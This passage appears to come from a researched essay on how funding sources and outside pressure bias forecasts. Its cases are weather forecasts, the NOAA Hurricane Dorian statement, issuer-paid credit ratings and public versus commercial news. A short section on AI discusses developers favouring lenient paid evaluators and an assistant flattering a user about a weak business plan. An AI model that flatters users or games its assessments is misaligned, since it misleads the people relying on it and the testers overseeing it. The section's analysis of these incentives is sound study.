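The Weather Channel's motives are hard to prove because faulty software and commercial pressure can produce the same error. Raymond and Taylor (2021), in *Tell all the truth, but tell it slant*, found a case where the error was linked to something unrelated to meteorology. In the late 19th century, The New York Times switched from government weather reports to its own. When it made its own forecasts, it predicted fair weather 14.2 percentage points more often on days when the Giants, the local baseball team, were due to play at home.

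Poor forecasting alone would not produce this pattern, because rain does not depend on the baseball schedule. The bias was also larger when the team was higher in the rankings. Raymond and Taylor conclude that the bias is consistent with a demand-driven motive, because readers who hoped to watch a game liked to read that it would be sunny. This does not rule out pressure from the club or from businesses that profited when the team played, which would make the bias funder-driven.

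The Times leaned towards sunshine and the Weather Channel towards rain, yet writers have explained both as attempts to please the audience. Because this explanation can account for errors in either direction, it needs separate evidence of what the audience wanted. The baseball schedule provides some for the Times, but the evidence for the Weather Channel is mainly Rose's remark.

The Times biased its forecasts even though readers could see by evening whether it had rained. No single wrong forecast could have revealed the bias, which shows up only when someone compares many game days with many other days, as Raymond and Taylor did more than a century later.

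### Hurricane Dorian

Public forecasters have superiors to please, some of whom intervened in September 2019. The Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. On 1 September, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Donald Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". The Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, then tweeted that the state "will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". Many people thought the office was correcting the president. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found that the office was answering worried residents, with no evidence that it knew of the president's tweet.

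Four days later the president's acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked the Secretary of Commerce for a correction, an explanation or both. In an unsigned statement on 6 September, NOAA pointed out that its own products had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama, and criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities.

The statement was technically correct. A map from the morning of 1 September showed a 5–10% chance of such winds in a small part of Alabama, so "any" was too strong. But the statement left out almost all the context needed to judge that chance. Birmingham's forecasters told the inspector general that the probability had been falling, and that they usually wait for a 30–40% chance before issuing even a watch, the lower level of alert. The same map showed an equal chance for Cuba, although one forecaster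 said there was no way the storm would turn in that direction.

The Brier rule allows a rough comparison of the two errors. If the true chance was 5–10%, treating it as zero adds at most 0.01 to the expected score, while treating it as 60%, one reading of "most likely", adds at least 0.25. NOAA publicly criticised only the smaller error.

Officials disagree about how the criticism got into the statement. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, said they objected to naming Birmingham and that Commerce officials overruled them. The Commerce officials did not recall any objection. Jacobs said he felt that jobs were at stake, though the inspector general found no credible evidence of direct threats to fire people. He considered resigning or refusing to issue the statement, but decided that he could do more good by toning it down, because he thought the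 department would issue something worse without him.

An outside panel from the National Academy of Public Administration investigated the statement for NOAA and concluded that senior Commerce officials had largely driven it, according to The Hill's *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*. Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted the panel's finding that Jacobs and Roberts had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy "intentionally, knowingly, or in reckless disregard" of it. The panel cleared NOAA's leaders of a separate charge that they had improperly restricted scientists' contact with the media.

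The people with the most power over NOAA's message faced little penalty for slanting it. The policy covered only NOAA's staff, not the officials who had applied the pressure. Volz recommended training, clearer rules and an integrity policy for the Commerce Department itself. Trump had nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA permanently, and the nomination was before the Senate when the panel's report came out, according to the American Institute of Physics.

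The inspector general warned that the rebuke could have a "chilling effect" on forecasters' future safety messages. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), she also complained that the Commerce Department was obstructing publication of her full report, which the department denied. The department's chief of staff, Michael Walsh, called her findings "unsupported" and accused her of quoting selectively, according to Courthouse News.

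The pressure was over what NOAA said about a forecast five days after the event, and the investigations do not describe any official altering the forecasts. Meteorologists routinely compare forecasts with the actual weather, so a political change to one would probably have shown up as an error. No one scores press statements that way, and NOAA's criticism of its Birmingham office had no effect on the score for Dorian's predicted path.

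### A company takes the lead

By 2026 the most accurate hurricane track forecasts came from a company, Google DeepMind, whose AI model predicts the path and strength of tropical storms. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model was beating every other publicly available source of guidance on storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official track forecasts of the National Hurricane Center, the part of the Weather Service that monitors these storms.

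The model did well again in October, when Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast the right stretch of coast from the start, while conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. Lowry's comparison is stronger evidence than a single storm because it covers most of a season across three ocean basins. His figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, so they do not depend on the company's own account.

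DeepMind's lead reflects capability more than any difference in honesty. Storm track forecasts are scored by the distance between the predicted and actual positions, so shading a forecast to please an audience would do little to improve its score. The lead also doesn't generalize to other companies or AI models. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, stresses that AI hurricane models differ from one another and that DeepMind's is the leading one.

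The official forecasts also depend partly on the company's. The Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025, the model's first season, and weighs it alongside other guidance. Without it, the center would probably have been further behind. In August 2026 the company released the model for others to use. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the model's forecasts as accurate enough to give an extra day of warning.

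### What quick public scoring changes

Learning the outcome quickly is of limited use unless someone keeps the forecasts. The Weather Channel did not archive its own, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day for 14 months. Such a record makes shading much easier to detect, which raises q in the shading model for both companies and public agencies. Comparing the forecasts with the weather can reveal a company that exaggerates the chance of rain to please viewers, and would also reveal an agency that played down storms to please a minister.

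A published record also gives honest staff an argument against their superiors. A meteorologist at a television company can warn the marketing department that a rival will publish the error, and a government forecaster can give a political appointee much the same warning. This protection is weaker when a bad score has no consequences. The Weather Service does not lose subscribers if its forecasts run five points low, and the Weather Channel's viewers may never read a meteorology journal. A buyer can create a penalty by tying payment to the score.

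Providers can still choose which of their forecasts can be scored. The Weather Service left low chances blank, and a scorer who skipped the blanks would have missed much of its error. A company could improve its average score by dropping its worst long-range forecasts, which would also spare its users some bad advice. It could also stop forecasting for places where the weather is hard to predict, which would raise its average without helping users. The scorer therefore needs to decide in advance which forecasts count and how to treat missing ones.

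Public scoring also lets providers learn from each other without having to trust each other's motives. The Hurricane Center could compare the tracks predicted by Google's hurricane model with where the storms went, without needing to know why Google was building the model or whether the company would still care about it in ten years.

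## Credit ratings paid for by issuers, investors or the public

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay its debts. Unlike a rain forecast, which anyone can check the next day, a rating may take years to check. Borrowers, investors and public institutions have all paid for ratings, sometimes of the same companies in the same years, so researchers can compare the results.

A company can borrow from many investors at once by selling bonds, which promise regular interest and repayment on a fixed date. A rating agency grades how likely the company is to keep that promise. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted, meaning they have failed to pay what they owe. Each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade" or "junk". S&P, Moody's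 and Fitch dominate the industry.

### What a borrower gains from a higher rating

Investors accept a lower return on a bond that looks safer, so a higher rating makes borrowing cheaper. Rules also restrict many pension funds and money market funds to investment-grade bonds, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* American insurers may buy riskier bonds but must then hold more capital to absorb losses. According to Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, they need $0.40 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A− or higher, $1.30 for bonds between BBB+ and BBB−, and $4.60 for bonds between BB+ and BB−. When a company slips one notch, from BBB− to BB+, its bonds fall below investment grade. It loses some possible lenders, and its bonds become more expensive for insurers to hold, even if its finances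 have barely changed.

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, an arrangement called investor-pays. Moody's began charging the companies it rated in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, which still dominates, the issuer (the borrower that sells the bond) pays for the rating and everyone else reads it for free. Investors want an accurate rating, but the issuer paying for it wants a high one.

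### When S&P changed who paid

For about four years, S&P and Moody's rated the same bonds but charged different people. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study the effect of the payer, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that changed a bond's actual risk, such as a recession, should have affected both ratings.

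While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise reduced yields by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in interest, which implies a typical bond issue of about $51 million.

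S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain. A general relaxation of S&P's standards would presumably have raised the ratings of other bonds too. The pattern is what one would expect if paying for ratings gave issuers bargaining power.

However, the comparison does not show which ratings were right. If S&P was too harsh before 1974, the rise could have been a correction. Bonsall (2014) argues for something close to this in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. An issuer that hires an agency can show it confidential information, such as internal forecasts, that an agency working for investors might never see.

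Bonsall studied the switch at each agency, comparing the change there with the change at the agency that had not switched. Relative to the investor-paid agency, the issuer-paid agency became more accurate at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. The companies it rated more optimistically than the other agency did went on to earn higher profits, so its optimism had some basis in fact.

Other evidence supports the idea that agencies know things investors do not. In 2000, American regulators restricted companies from giving inside information to selected investors, but let them keep giving it to rating agencies. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings?* (2011) cites research by Jorion, Liu and Shi which found that share prices moved more in response to rating changes after the rule took effect, presumably because the ratings now contained more information that investors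 did not already have.

### How ratings can become both higher and more informative

The two findings are compatible, because private information can improve ratings while payment inflates them. Suppose 100 companies look identical in their published accounts, and 10 of them will default. Confidential figures would show that half have a 2% risk of default and half an 18% risk. An agency that sees only the published accounts gives them all the same grade, one that implies a 10% risk. An agency with the confidential figures could grade both groups accurately, or it could upgrade the safer companies and leave the riskier ones' grade unchanged.

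| Agency | Stated risk, safer half | Stated risk, riskier half | Average stated risk | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees published accounts only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| Sees confidential figures, reports honestly | 2% | 18% | 10% | 0.0836 |
| Sees confidential figures, spares the riskier half | 2% | 10% | 6% | 0.0868 |

The agency that rates its riskier clients leniently is both more optimistic and more accurate than the agency that sees only published accounts. Because of its leniency, investors get only half the improvement that the confidential figures made possible. Someone who compared it only with the agency that lacks those figures would correctly conclude that charging issuers had improved ratings, but might miss that the ratings could have been better still.

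The harm also depends on how people use the grade. An investor choosing between two bonds mainly needs the riskier one to have the lower grade, and the lenient agency provides that. A pension fund whose rules permit any bond with at most a 10% risk of default needs each grade to mean a fixed level of risk. If it relied on the lenient agency, it would end up with bonds that have an 18% risk.

Ratings can also rise without leniency. An agency that grades cautiously when it knows little will raise its average grade as it learns more. This could explain part of the rise in S&P's ratings, and why the rise was concentrated among weaker companies, where confidential information may matter most. Higher fees could also pay for more thorough analysis. The 1970s studies are therefore good evidence that who paid affected the ratings, but weaker evidence that investors were worse off.

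### Competition and slow feedback

Rating agencies often say that their reputation keeps them honest. Becker and Milbourn quote S&P as claiming that "reputation is more important than revenues". This only works if investors can recognise a bad rating, and they would find that hard from their own experience. Suppose an investor holds bonds from 50 companies whose grade implies a 2% risk of default over three years. If defaults are independent, the investor has a 36% chance of seeing none in that time when the grade is right, and still a 13% chance when the true risk is twice as high. Real defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a lenient agency can look accurate for years.

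Many politicians and regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P made it possible to test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, rail, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether the older agencies' ratings changed most in the industries where Fitch gained most.

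Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose where competition from Fitch increased, and they became less closely related to the yields investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

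In the industries where Fitch grew fastest, accounting figures such as profits and debts predicted default as well as they did elsewhere, so the problem seems to be the ratings, not that defaults were unusually hard to predict. Fitch also doesn't appear to have picked industries where borrowing was booming. These checks make it more plausible that competition caused the decline, but industries can differ in ways that no researcher measured, and economists still disagree about the effect.

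Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, so a rival that threatens those profits weakens its reason to be strict. In the earlier shading model, this would lower R, the loss from exposure. A rival also lets a dissatisfied issuer go elsewhere, which raises *a*, the gain from pleasing it. The second effect seems at least as plausible, since Moody's did not appear to be short of future profits. Its revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007.

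### Moody's sells its shares

Moody's already charged issuers when it separated from the business information company Dun & Bradstreet and became a listed company in October 2000, so the effects of the listing can be distinguished from those of charging issuers. Former employees later told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that the culture had changed. One of them, the former managing director Eric Kolchinsky, said that Moody's had gone from resembling an academic department to a culture "which values revenues at all costs".

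*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012), a preliminary draft, compares Moody's with S&P, which remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. On new bonds, Moody's was on average 0.30 notches stricter than S&P from 1995 to 1999 and 0.29 notches more generous from 2001 to 2005. S&P's ratings showed no sign of a change, so the shift seems to have come from Moody's. The shift was greater for large issuers, whose business was worth more, and for companies near the top of their S&P grade, which had the best chance of getting a higher grade from Moody's.

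Fitch's rise does not easily explain this result, because S&P faced the same new rival. The timing also fits, since the researchers found that ratings had clearly eased even when they compared only 1999 with 2001. As with S&P in the 1970s, though, more generous ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Moody's had a reputation for severity, and in 1994 a trade magazine ran an article titled "Why Everyone Hates Moody's".

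### Downgrades that cost the client money

A newer study looks at agencies' decisions after the first rating. Some loan contracts raise the borrower's interest rate automatically if its credit rating falls. For example, a $2.25 billion credit facility for The Walt Disney Company in 2005 charged the same rate at A+ and A, but a higher rate at A−, which would have cost Disney up to $225,000 more a year.

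In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) tested whether agencies spare their clients expensive downgrades. They studied 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016, and compared each borrower with itself at times when a downgrade would have cost it more or less. On average, the chance of a downgrade was about 2.6% per quarter. When the extra interest from a downgrade was one standard deviation (about 12 basis points) higher, the chance fell by 0.67 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, and the downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later. Under their own guidelines, agencies are supposed to ignore a rating's effect on the borrower.

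The reluctance was greatest when that agency's rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to bring the agency more profit. It was absent for loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade would not trigger a higher rate. The pattern persisted among oil, gas and mining companies when commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. Everybody could see that these companies were in trouble, which suggests that the pattern did not arise because borrowers facing an expensive downgrade hid bad news better.

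Bonsall's defence of the issuer-pays model is harder to apply here. Confidential good news could justify a high rating, but to explain these results it would have to arrive just when a downgrade became expensive, and companies facing costlier downgrades did not go on to do better than others. But the study covers one particular kind of loan and does not measure whether issuer-paid ratings are worse overall than investor-paid ones would have been.

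Legal penalties did not visibly change the agencies' behaviour. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the US government over its ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. Both promised to improve their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to impose expensive downgrades after S&P's settlement, but the study's data end less than two years later, before Moody's settled. A large penalty may have little effect if detection is unlikely, and it is hard to prove that an agency should have downgraded a particular company five months earlier.

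Informed investors partly protected themselves. Banks charged interest margins about 6% higher on loans where a downgrade would have cost the borrower more, as if they expected the agencies to be slow to downgrade. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and the buyers seem to have demanded less compensation for the risk. The evidence on resale comes from only 75 loans, but it suggests that the investors who knew least about the conflict of interest bore more of its cost.

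### Charging investors instead

Returning to investor-pays would remove the issuer's direct financial hold over the agency, but it would be hard to get enough investors to pay. Suppose a bond costs $100,000 to rate, and the rating is worth $2,000 to each of 100 investors, or $200,000 in total. Each investor would prefer to free-ride by letting the others pay, then borrowing a copy or watching what the subscribers buy. If more than half of them do this, the agency cannot cover its costs at a price the rest will accept.

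*Alternatives for issuer-paid credit rating agencies* (Bongaerts, 2014) models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies and finds that the investor-paid ones generally cannot survive. In a later model, *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid ratings are more accurate but still cannot take over the market, and they leave society worse off because two agencies spend money studying the same borrower. Free-riding may also explain why issuer-pays has lasted despite decades of criticism. An issuer is a single customer with a strong reason to pay, and it wants as many people as possible to see the rating.

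Investors may not want accurate ratings either. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, from Competition Policy International, quotes a warning that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". An insurer's managers, for example, often want bonds that pay high yields but require the insurer to hold little capital. The yield reflects how risky the market thinks a bond is, while the capital requirement depends on its rating, so the ideal purchase for them is a risky bond with a safe rating.

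Fazeli looked for signs of this at Egan-Jones, an American agency that charges investors. Among recently issued corporate bonds in 2013–2015, Egan-Jones was most likely to give the highest-yielding ones a better rating than their other characteristics would predict. The effect was stronger near the border between investment grade and junk, where a better rating helps an insurer most. Moody's ratings showed no such pattern. These results are what one would expect if an agency were serving investors who wanted to get around the capital rules. However, the study covers only two years, and Egan-Jones might sincerely have thought the market was too pessimistic about these bonds.

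Direct comparisons favour neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with the three big issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate, or less accurate by some measures. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, which spared investors some sudden large downgrades but led to more reversals. Bond and share prices reacted more to rating changes by the issuer-paid agencies.

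Banks also grade their own borrowers, and they lose money if they lend to the wrong ones. Credit Benchmark combines these grades and sells the result. In *Discriminatory Power of Consensus Ratings*, it compared the combined grades with S&P's ratings for borrowers that both covered between July 2015 and June 2025. It used the Gini ratio, which is 1 if every defaulter had a worse grade than every survivor and 0 if the grades were no better than chance. The banks' ratings scored 0.88 and S&P's scored 0.91. Credit Benchmark had no reason to flatter S&P, so this is some evidence that issuer-paid ratings can rank borrowers well. It doesn't show that those ratings are free of inflation, because the Gini ratio depends only on their order. S&P would have scored the same if it had raised every rating by one notch.

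### When rules depend on ratings

Cole and Cooley argue in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than the choice of who pays has. In their theoretical model, charging investors works well if the agency can prevent free-riding, and charging issuers works well if issuers have to disclose every rating they obtain, so that they cannot hide the bad ones.

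Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied the introduction of ratings in 1909 because no financial regulation yet required their use, and found that they gave investors useful information. Once a rule depends on the grade, a high rating has value even to people who know that it is wrong. An insurer that considers a BBB− bond to be junk still needs only $1.30 of capital for it instead of $4.60. Investors' scepticism therefore no longer punishes a lenient agency as it should.

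This argument explains the Egan-Jones results better than any theory that blames issuers' fees, but it explains the events of the 1970s less well. Jiang and colleagues compared two ratings of the same bond. Any rule that relied on ratings applied to the bond throughout, yet S&P's ratings rose when it changed who paid. The loans that Herpfer and Maturana studied also complicate the argument, because private contracts gave those ratings their extra value. Removing every mention of ratings from regulations would leave that pressure in place. Payment and reliance probably reinforce each other, because reliance makes a good rating more valuable and the issuer-pays model lets the issuer reward the agency for giving one.

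### Ratings as a public good

A third possibility is to fund ratings as governments fund roads, as Duan and Van Laere (2012) argue in *A public good approach to credit ratings*. One person's use of a published rating does not reduce its value to anyone else, and free-riding is not a problem if nobody has to sell the rating. Jin-Chuan Duan had already begun to put the idea into practice at the National University of Singapore. According to Daily FT's *Singapore university seeks to break hold of credit-rating goliaths*, he set aside S$7 million for the project out of frustration with the debate that followed the financial crisis.

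The resulting nonprofit, the Credit Research Initiative, has run since July 2009. It covers more than 92,000 listed companies in 136 economies, publishes its methods and updates its estimates daily at no charge. Issuers pay nothing for the estimates. Each one is a probability of default, such as 0.4% within a year, which outsiders can check against actual defaults more easily than a letter grade. A statistical model calculates the figure, so analysts have less room to favour a particular company. The organisation lists the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank among the users of its data, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot dataset on small businesses.

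This is evidence that public-interest funding can sustain a large rating service for more than a decade, but there is much less evidence about whether its ratings are more accurate. Van Laere (2012), in *A Lead-Lag Investigation of RMI PD and CRA Ratings*, compared the service's estimates with agency ratings for three companies that collapsed (Enron, Lehman Brothers and MF Global). According to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, the big agencies kept Enron and Lehman at investment grade until days before they filed for bankruptcy, so almost any more pessimistic method would look good in these cases. A fair test would also count the companies that the model flagged as high-risk but that survived.

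The Initiative's letter grades cannot serve as an independent check on inflation either. The Credit Research Initiative's *PDiR2.0 White Paper* (2021) explains that the Initiative converts its probabilities into letters so that the results resemble the historical pattern of grades at S&P or Moody's. An earlier version had rated too many companies AAA compared with those agencies. If the commercial agencies have been too generous across the board, the conversion will tend to copy their generosity into the letter grades, though not into the underlying probabilities.

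The project also hasn't faced the pressure that comes with being a recognised agency. It tells users not to rely on its data where a law requires ratings from an official agency. An insurer therefore cannot reduce its capital requirement by choosing a bond that the Initiative rates highly, and a company has less reason to lobby for a better score. That would change if regulators adopted its grades. A public agency with official status might also have to rate its own government's bonds or state-owned companies, and the finance minister would then be funding the agency while having an interest in its ratings. The World Economics Association's *The case for public credit rating agencies* suggests starting more modestly, with a public agency that checks private agencies' ratings.

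### What carries over to AI

The closest match in AI is a developer that pays an outside firm to assess its model and shows customers the result. Like a rating agency, the testing firm wants to be hired again, and the customers who rely on its report do not pay for it. If several firms offer such tests, the developer can favour the more lenient ones. Assigning testers at random, as an experiment in Gujarat did with auditors, would take that choice away from the developer.

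Bonsall's results are a reason not to dismiss these paid assessments. A developer can give a tester it has hired access to unreleased models and internal records, so even a generous report may contain more information than an outsider's. The design that Jiang and colleagues used would help to measure this generosity. One tester paid by the developer and another paid by buyers could assess the same model on the same questions. AI testers also have an advantage over rating agencies, because they can often repeat a test within days, whereas a company's next three years happen only once. Others can catch a lenient tester more easily if they have access to the model and the questions.

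The ratings evidence also suggests looking for leniency towards models that would otherwise just miss a required score. If a hospital will buy only models that score at least 95% for accuracy, a developer whose model scores 94% has far more to gain from a generous tester than one whose model scores 80% or 99%. Moody's experience is more relevant to testing firms that sell shares to the public than to AI developers that do so, because the developers are in the position of the companies that Moody's rated.

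The comparison with credit ratings is weaker for an assistant that flatters its user, because the person reading the answer is often also paying for it. Egan-Jones is the nearest equivalent, but even there the insurers wanted a lenient rating because it satisfied a regulator. A user told that a weak business plan is ready for investors usually has no regulator to satisfy and loses their own money if they believe it. Free-riding is also less of a threat to an AI subscription than to an investor-paid agency, because thousands of people can use the same bond rating, while an answer about one person's business plan is of little use to anyone else.

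## Public and commercial broadcasting

Researchers track the accuracy of weather forecasts and credit ratings, but nobody does the same for the evening news. Viewers sometimes catch a false statement, but they rarely learn which stories a bulletin left out. In many countries a public broadcaster competes with commercial ones for the same audience, so researchers can compare what their viewers know. Several governments have also used public television for their own ends, which provides evidence about political pressure.

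### Money and duties

Some public broadcasters get most of their income from a licence fee, a charge on households that watch television. The BBC is one example, and NHK in Japan has a similar fee. Others, such as Canada's CBC, receive a grant that the legislature approves each year. Commercial broadcasters such as Britain's ITV depend mostly on advertising. Many organisations combine these sources. Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, receives a licence fee and also sells advertising. Britain's Channel 4 is publicly owned but earns most of its money from advertising.

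Politicians have some control over every form of public funding for broadcasters. Households pay the licence fee, but ministers or parliaments usually set its level. A yearly grant gives politicians more frequent chances to punish unwelcome coverage.

Public broadcasters usually have a legal duty to report accurately and impartially. In Britain the duty also applies to commercial television and radio. Their news must meet a code requiring "due accuracy" and "due impartiality", according to *The relationship between the use of PSBs for news and societal outcomes* (2025), a study by Ofcom, which enforces the code. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a report on a space launch need not give equal time to people who think the Earth is flat.

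The effects of a broadcaster's mandate and its funding can therefore be separated in Britain, though not perfectly. The BBC and ITV must meet the same standard of accuracy, so that standard cannot explain any difference in their news. But the BBC is funded by a licence fee and ITV by advertising, and the BBC also has further duties under its charter.

### What viewers of public news know

*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people learn more from public television news than from commercial news. It used online surveys from 2010 in Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Each survey had 10 to 16 questions about current events, some on hard news, such as politics and foreign affairs, and others on soft news, such as sport and celebrities.

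People who already follow politics may choose public news, in which case they would score well whatever they watched. The researchers tried to remove this effect with propensity score matching, which has three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each person is to watch public news at least five days a week, given their age, education, interest in news and use of newspapers and radio.
2. Match the regular viewers with people who had a similar estimated likelihood but watched less often.
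3. Compare the quiz scores of the two groups.

Suppose 60 of 100 people with a strong interest in politics watch public news regularly, and they average 8 out of 10 on a quiz while the other 40 average 7. Among 100 people with little interest, 20 watch and average 5, and the other 80 average 4. Overall, viewers average 7.25 and non-viewers average 5, a gap of 2.25 points. Matching people with the same level of interest reduces the gap to 1 point. Matching cannot adjust for anything the survey did not measure, such as a good memory for names, and Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that it probably removes only part of the problem.

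On average, people who watched public television knew more hard news than people who watched commercial news for the same amount of time. Neither kind of broadcaster had a clear advantage on soft news. The results varied widely between countries.

| Country | News viewing and overall knowledge | The public broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Both kinds of news raised scores, public news by much more | Mostly public money, strong legal independence, large audience |
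| Britain | BBC viewers scored higher than similar people, ITV viewers lower | Mostly public money, strong legal independence, large audience |
| Canada | Both raised scores, public news by somewhat more | More reliant on commercial income, smaller audience |
| Japan | Both raised scores, public news by somewhat more | Mostly public money, smaller audience |
| South Korea | Almost no difference | More reliant on commercial income, about a quarter of viewing |
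| Italy | Public news lowered scores and did worse than commercial news | More reliant on commercial income, weakest legal independence |

The result for ITV is odd, because watching even an uninformative bulletin should not reduce what people know. Soroka and colleagues suggest that time spent watching ITV may crowd out better sources, or that the matching did not remove every difference between the audiences. Channel 4's viewers scored between those of the BBC and ITV. Since Channel 4 and ITV both depend on advertising, advertising income alone cannot explain the gap between them. Channel 4 has no shareholders and has a public service remit, but it may also attract viewers who were better informed to begin with.

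The gap between public and commercial news tended to be wider where the public broadcaster got more of its income from public money, had a larger audience and was more legally independent. Public money may matter because a broadcaster that needs advertisers has reason to imitate its commercial rivals. A popular channel may expose people to news while they wait for a drama or a football match, and legal independence may leave editors freer to pursue stories that ministers dislike. The measure of independence was an index of 13 legal features, including how executives are appointed and dismissed and what the broadcaster must report to the government.

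Six countries are too few to tell these explanations apart. Norway and Britain have all three features, while Italy lacks two, so any one of the features, or something else these countries share, could explain the pattern. Soroka and colleagues say they cannot confirm the trends statistically. They also counted licence fees and parliamentary grants together as public money, so the study cannot show which works better.

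### Following the same people over time

One-time surveys cannot show whether people learned from the news or were already well informed. Strömbäck (2016), in *Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment*, reduced this problem by questioning the same 2,281 Swedes four times between April and September 2014, which included a European and a national election. In each of the last three rounds, they answered six questions about events since the previous round, so nobody could have known the answers beforehand. A limit of 20 seconds per question left little time to look them up.

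Strömbäck adjusted for age, gender, education, interest in politics and a test of general political knowledge. After this adjustment, daily viewers of *Rapport*, a public television news programme, answered about 0.5 to 0.6 more questions correctly than people who never watched it. That is a substantial difference, since the average score was between 2.3 and 3.3 out of six. Daily viewers of the news on TV4, a commercial channel, answered about 0.2 fewer questions correctly than people who never watched it, and this difference was statistically significant in two of the three rounds.

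However, *Aktuellt*, another news programme from the same public broadcaster, had a clear positive effect in only one round. The two programmes have the same owner and source of income, so ownership and funding cannot explain why viewers seemed to learn more from *Rapport*. Strömbäck concludes that ownership alone is not decisive and that format and content matter too. The analysis did not adjust for newspapers, radio or websites, from which *Rapport*'s viewers may have learned some of the answers.

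The British evidence is harder to interpret. Ofcom compared people who had used a public service broadcaster for news in the past month with people who had not, using a survey of 2,557 people from the summer of 2022. After adjusting for personal characteristics and other news sources, it estimated that 77.3% of users would answer at least four of six news questions correctly, compared with 72.3% of non-users. That gap is about as large as the one between people with a bachelor's degree and people whose highest qualification is the GCSE, an exam taken at 16. Users also trusted institutions more, rating them 6.36 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.72 among non-users.

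These figures are weak evidence about public funding, because British law treats ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 as public service broadcasters alongside the BBC. When Ofcom analysed the BBC separately, using it for news was associated with knowledge 3.8 percentage points higher and trust 0.52 points higher. Ofcom stresses that these correlations do not prove that the broadcasters caused the differences. Well-informed people who trust institutions may prefer the BBC.

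### Knowledge is not the same as accuracy

All three studies measure accuracy only indirectly. A bulletin about crime and celebrities could be entirely accurate but teach viewers nothing about parliament. Public broadcasters generally carry more hard news than commercial ones, which could explain their viewers' higher scores even if both make errors equally often. The difference in coverage matters for truthfulness because a bulletin can mislead by omission, but it is not evidence that commercial reporters get more facts wrong.

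Quizzes also tend to cover facts that nobody disputes. A broadcaster under political control could teach its viewers the name of the new finance minister while hiding the minister's debts, and those viewers would still do well on the quiz. Trust is an even less reliable measure. Ofcom's scale includes trust in the government, which a broadcaster could raise by covering up the government's failures.

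A direct test would check a random sample of factual statements from public and commercial bulletins against records, without telling the checkers which broadcaster made each one. It would also need a list of important events drawn up by outsiders, to reveal omissions. Such tests are scarce, partly because people disagree about which events were important. Research on advertising comes closer, because researchers can compare coverage with official records of safety recalls and investment returns.

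### Advertisers and the press

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Carmakers want as little coverage of recalls as possible, but readers want to know whether their cars are safe, so a newspaper that prints less about its biggest advertisers' recalls is unlikely to be doing so to please readers.

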